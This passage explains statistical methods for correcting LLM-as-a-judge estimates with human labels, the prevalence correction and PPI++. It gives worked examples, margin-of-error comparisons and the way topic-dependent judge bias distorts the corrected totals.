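where α is between 0 and 1. They prove that the total size of the errors can't increase. It falls if some judges err upwards and others downwards, because those errors partly cancel out. If all the errors have the same sign, the total stays exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA could reinforce a bias that most of the judges hold.

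### Correcting a total with human labels

Human labels can reveal a bias that all the judges share. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a large set of arguments is good, and a judge accepts or rejects each one. People label a small sample, which shows how often the judge accepts good arguments (q₁) and rejects bad ones (q₀). If the judge accepts a share p of the whole set, the corrected share of good arguments is

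θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge accepts 90% of good arguments, rejects 70% of bad ones and accepts 60% overall, then

θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

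We can check this by counting. Out of 50 good and 50 bad arguments, the judge accepts 45 good ones and 15 bad ones, for a total of 60. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which 15 acceptances were mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes between chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. It reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

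If people have to label a sample anyway, the developer could also ignore the judge and use the share of good arguments in that sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the correction with another method, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = (share that people call good in the sample) + λ × (judge's acceptance rate in the whole set − its rate in the sample).

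The weight λ is larger when the judge tracks the human labels more closely. For the judge in our example, it is about 0.63. If people call 48% of the sample good, and the judge accepts 57% of the sample and 60% of the whole set, the estimate is 0.48 + 0.63 × (0.60 − 0.57), or about 50%.

The table gives each method's approximate margin of error with 200 randomly chosen human labels, assuming the judge has scored a very large set of arguments and half of them are good.

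| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Correction with q₀ and q₁ | ±8.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

For this judge, the corrected score is less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. If half of the arguments are good and a judge recognises good and bad ones equally well, Lee and colleagues' formula requires the judge to be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

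The correction's main advantage is that the developer can measure q₀ and q₁ once and reuse them on new sets of arguments. The correction stays accurate even if a new set contains a different share of good arguments. PPI++ generally needs a new labelled sample for each set.

### When error rates change with the topic

Reusing q₀ and q₁ is safe only if the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often in every set, and belief bias breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge in our example leans towards Sunday opening. Suppose also that half the arguments on each side are good, and that the judge's rates for the two sides average to the 90% and 70% the developer measured on both sides together.

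| | Arguments for Sunday opening | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments accepted | 96% | 84% |
| Bad arguments rejected | 50% | 90% |
| All arguments accepted | 73% | 47% |
| Corrected share with the average error rates | 72% | 28% |
| Corrected share with each side's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

The judge accepts 60% across both sides together, and the correction changes this to the right answer, 50%. But it also widens the false gap between the sides from 26 to 43 points, because the formula divides every difference by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here. With a weaker judge, the divisor is smaller, so the correction exaggerates the gap more.

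Fiedler found the same problem in real data. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma was slightly more accurate, but the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
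| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the scores with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval did not reflect the error. Using separate error rates avoided a confident mistake but left the answer almost completely uncertain. Only PPI++ identified the right winner, but it overestimated the lead.

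Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ and q₁ with confidence intervals for each system, saying whether the correction uses the same values for every system, and weakening the conclusion if they differ. For arguments, the developer should also report them for each side of each topic. This soon requires many labels, since 100 for each side of 20 topics would come to 4,000.

These methods also treat the human labels as correct. If most of the labelers want the library to open on Sundays and accept weak arguments for Sunday opening, the correction will make the judge's totals reflect their bias. Using labels from equal numbers of supporters and opponents would reduce this problem.
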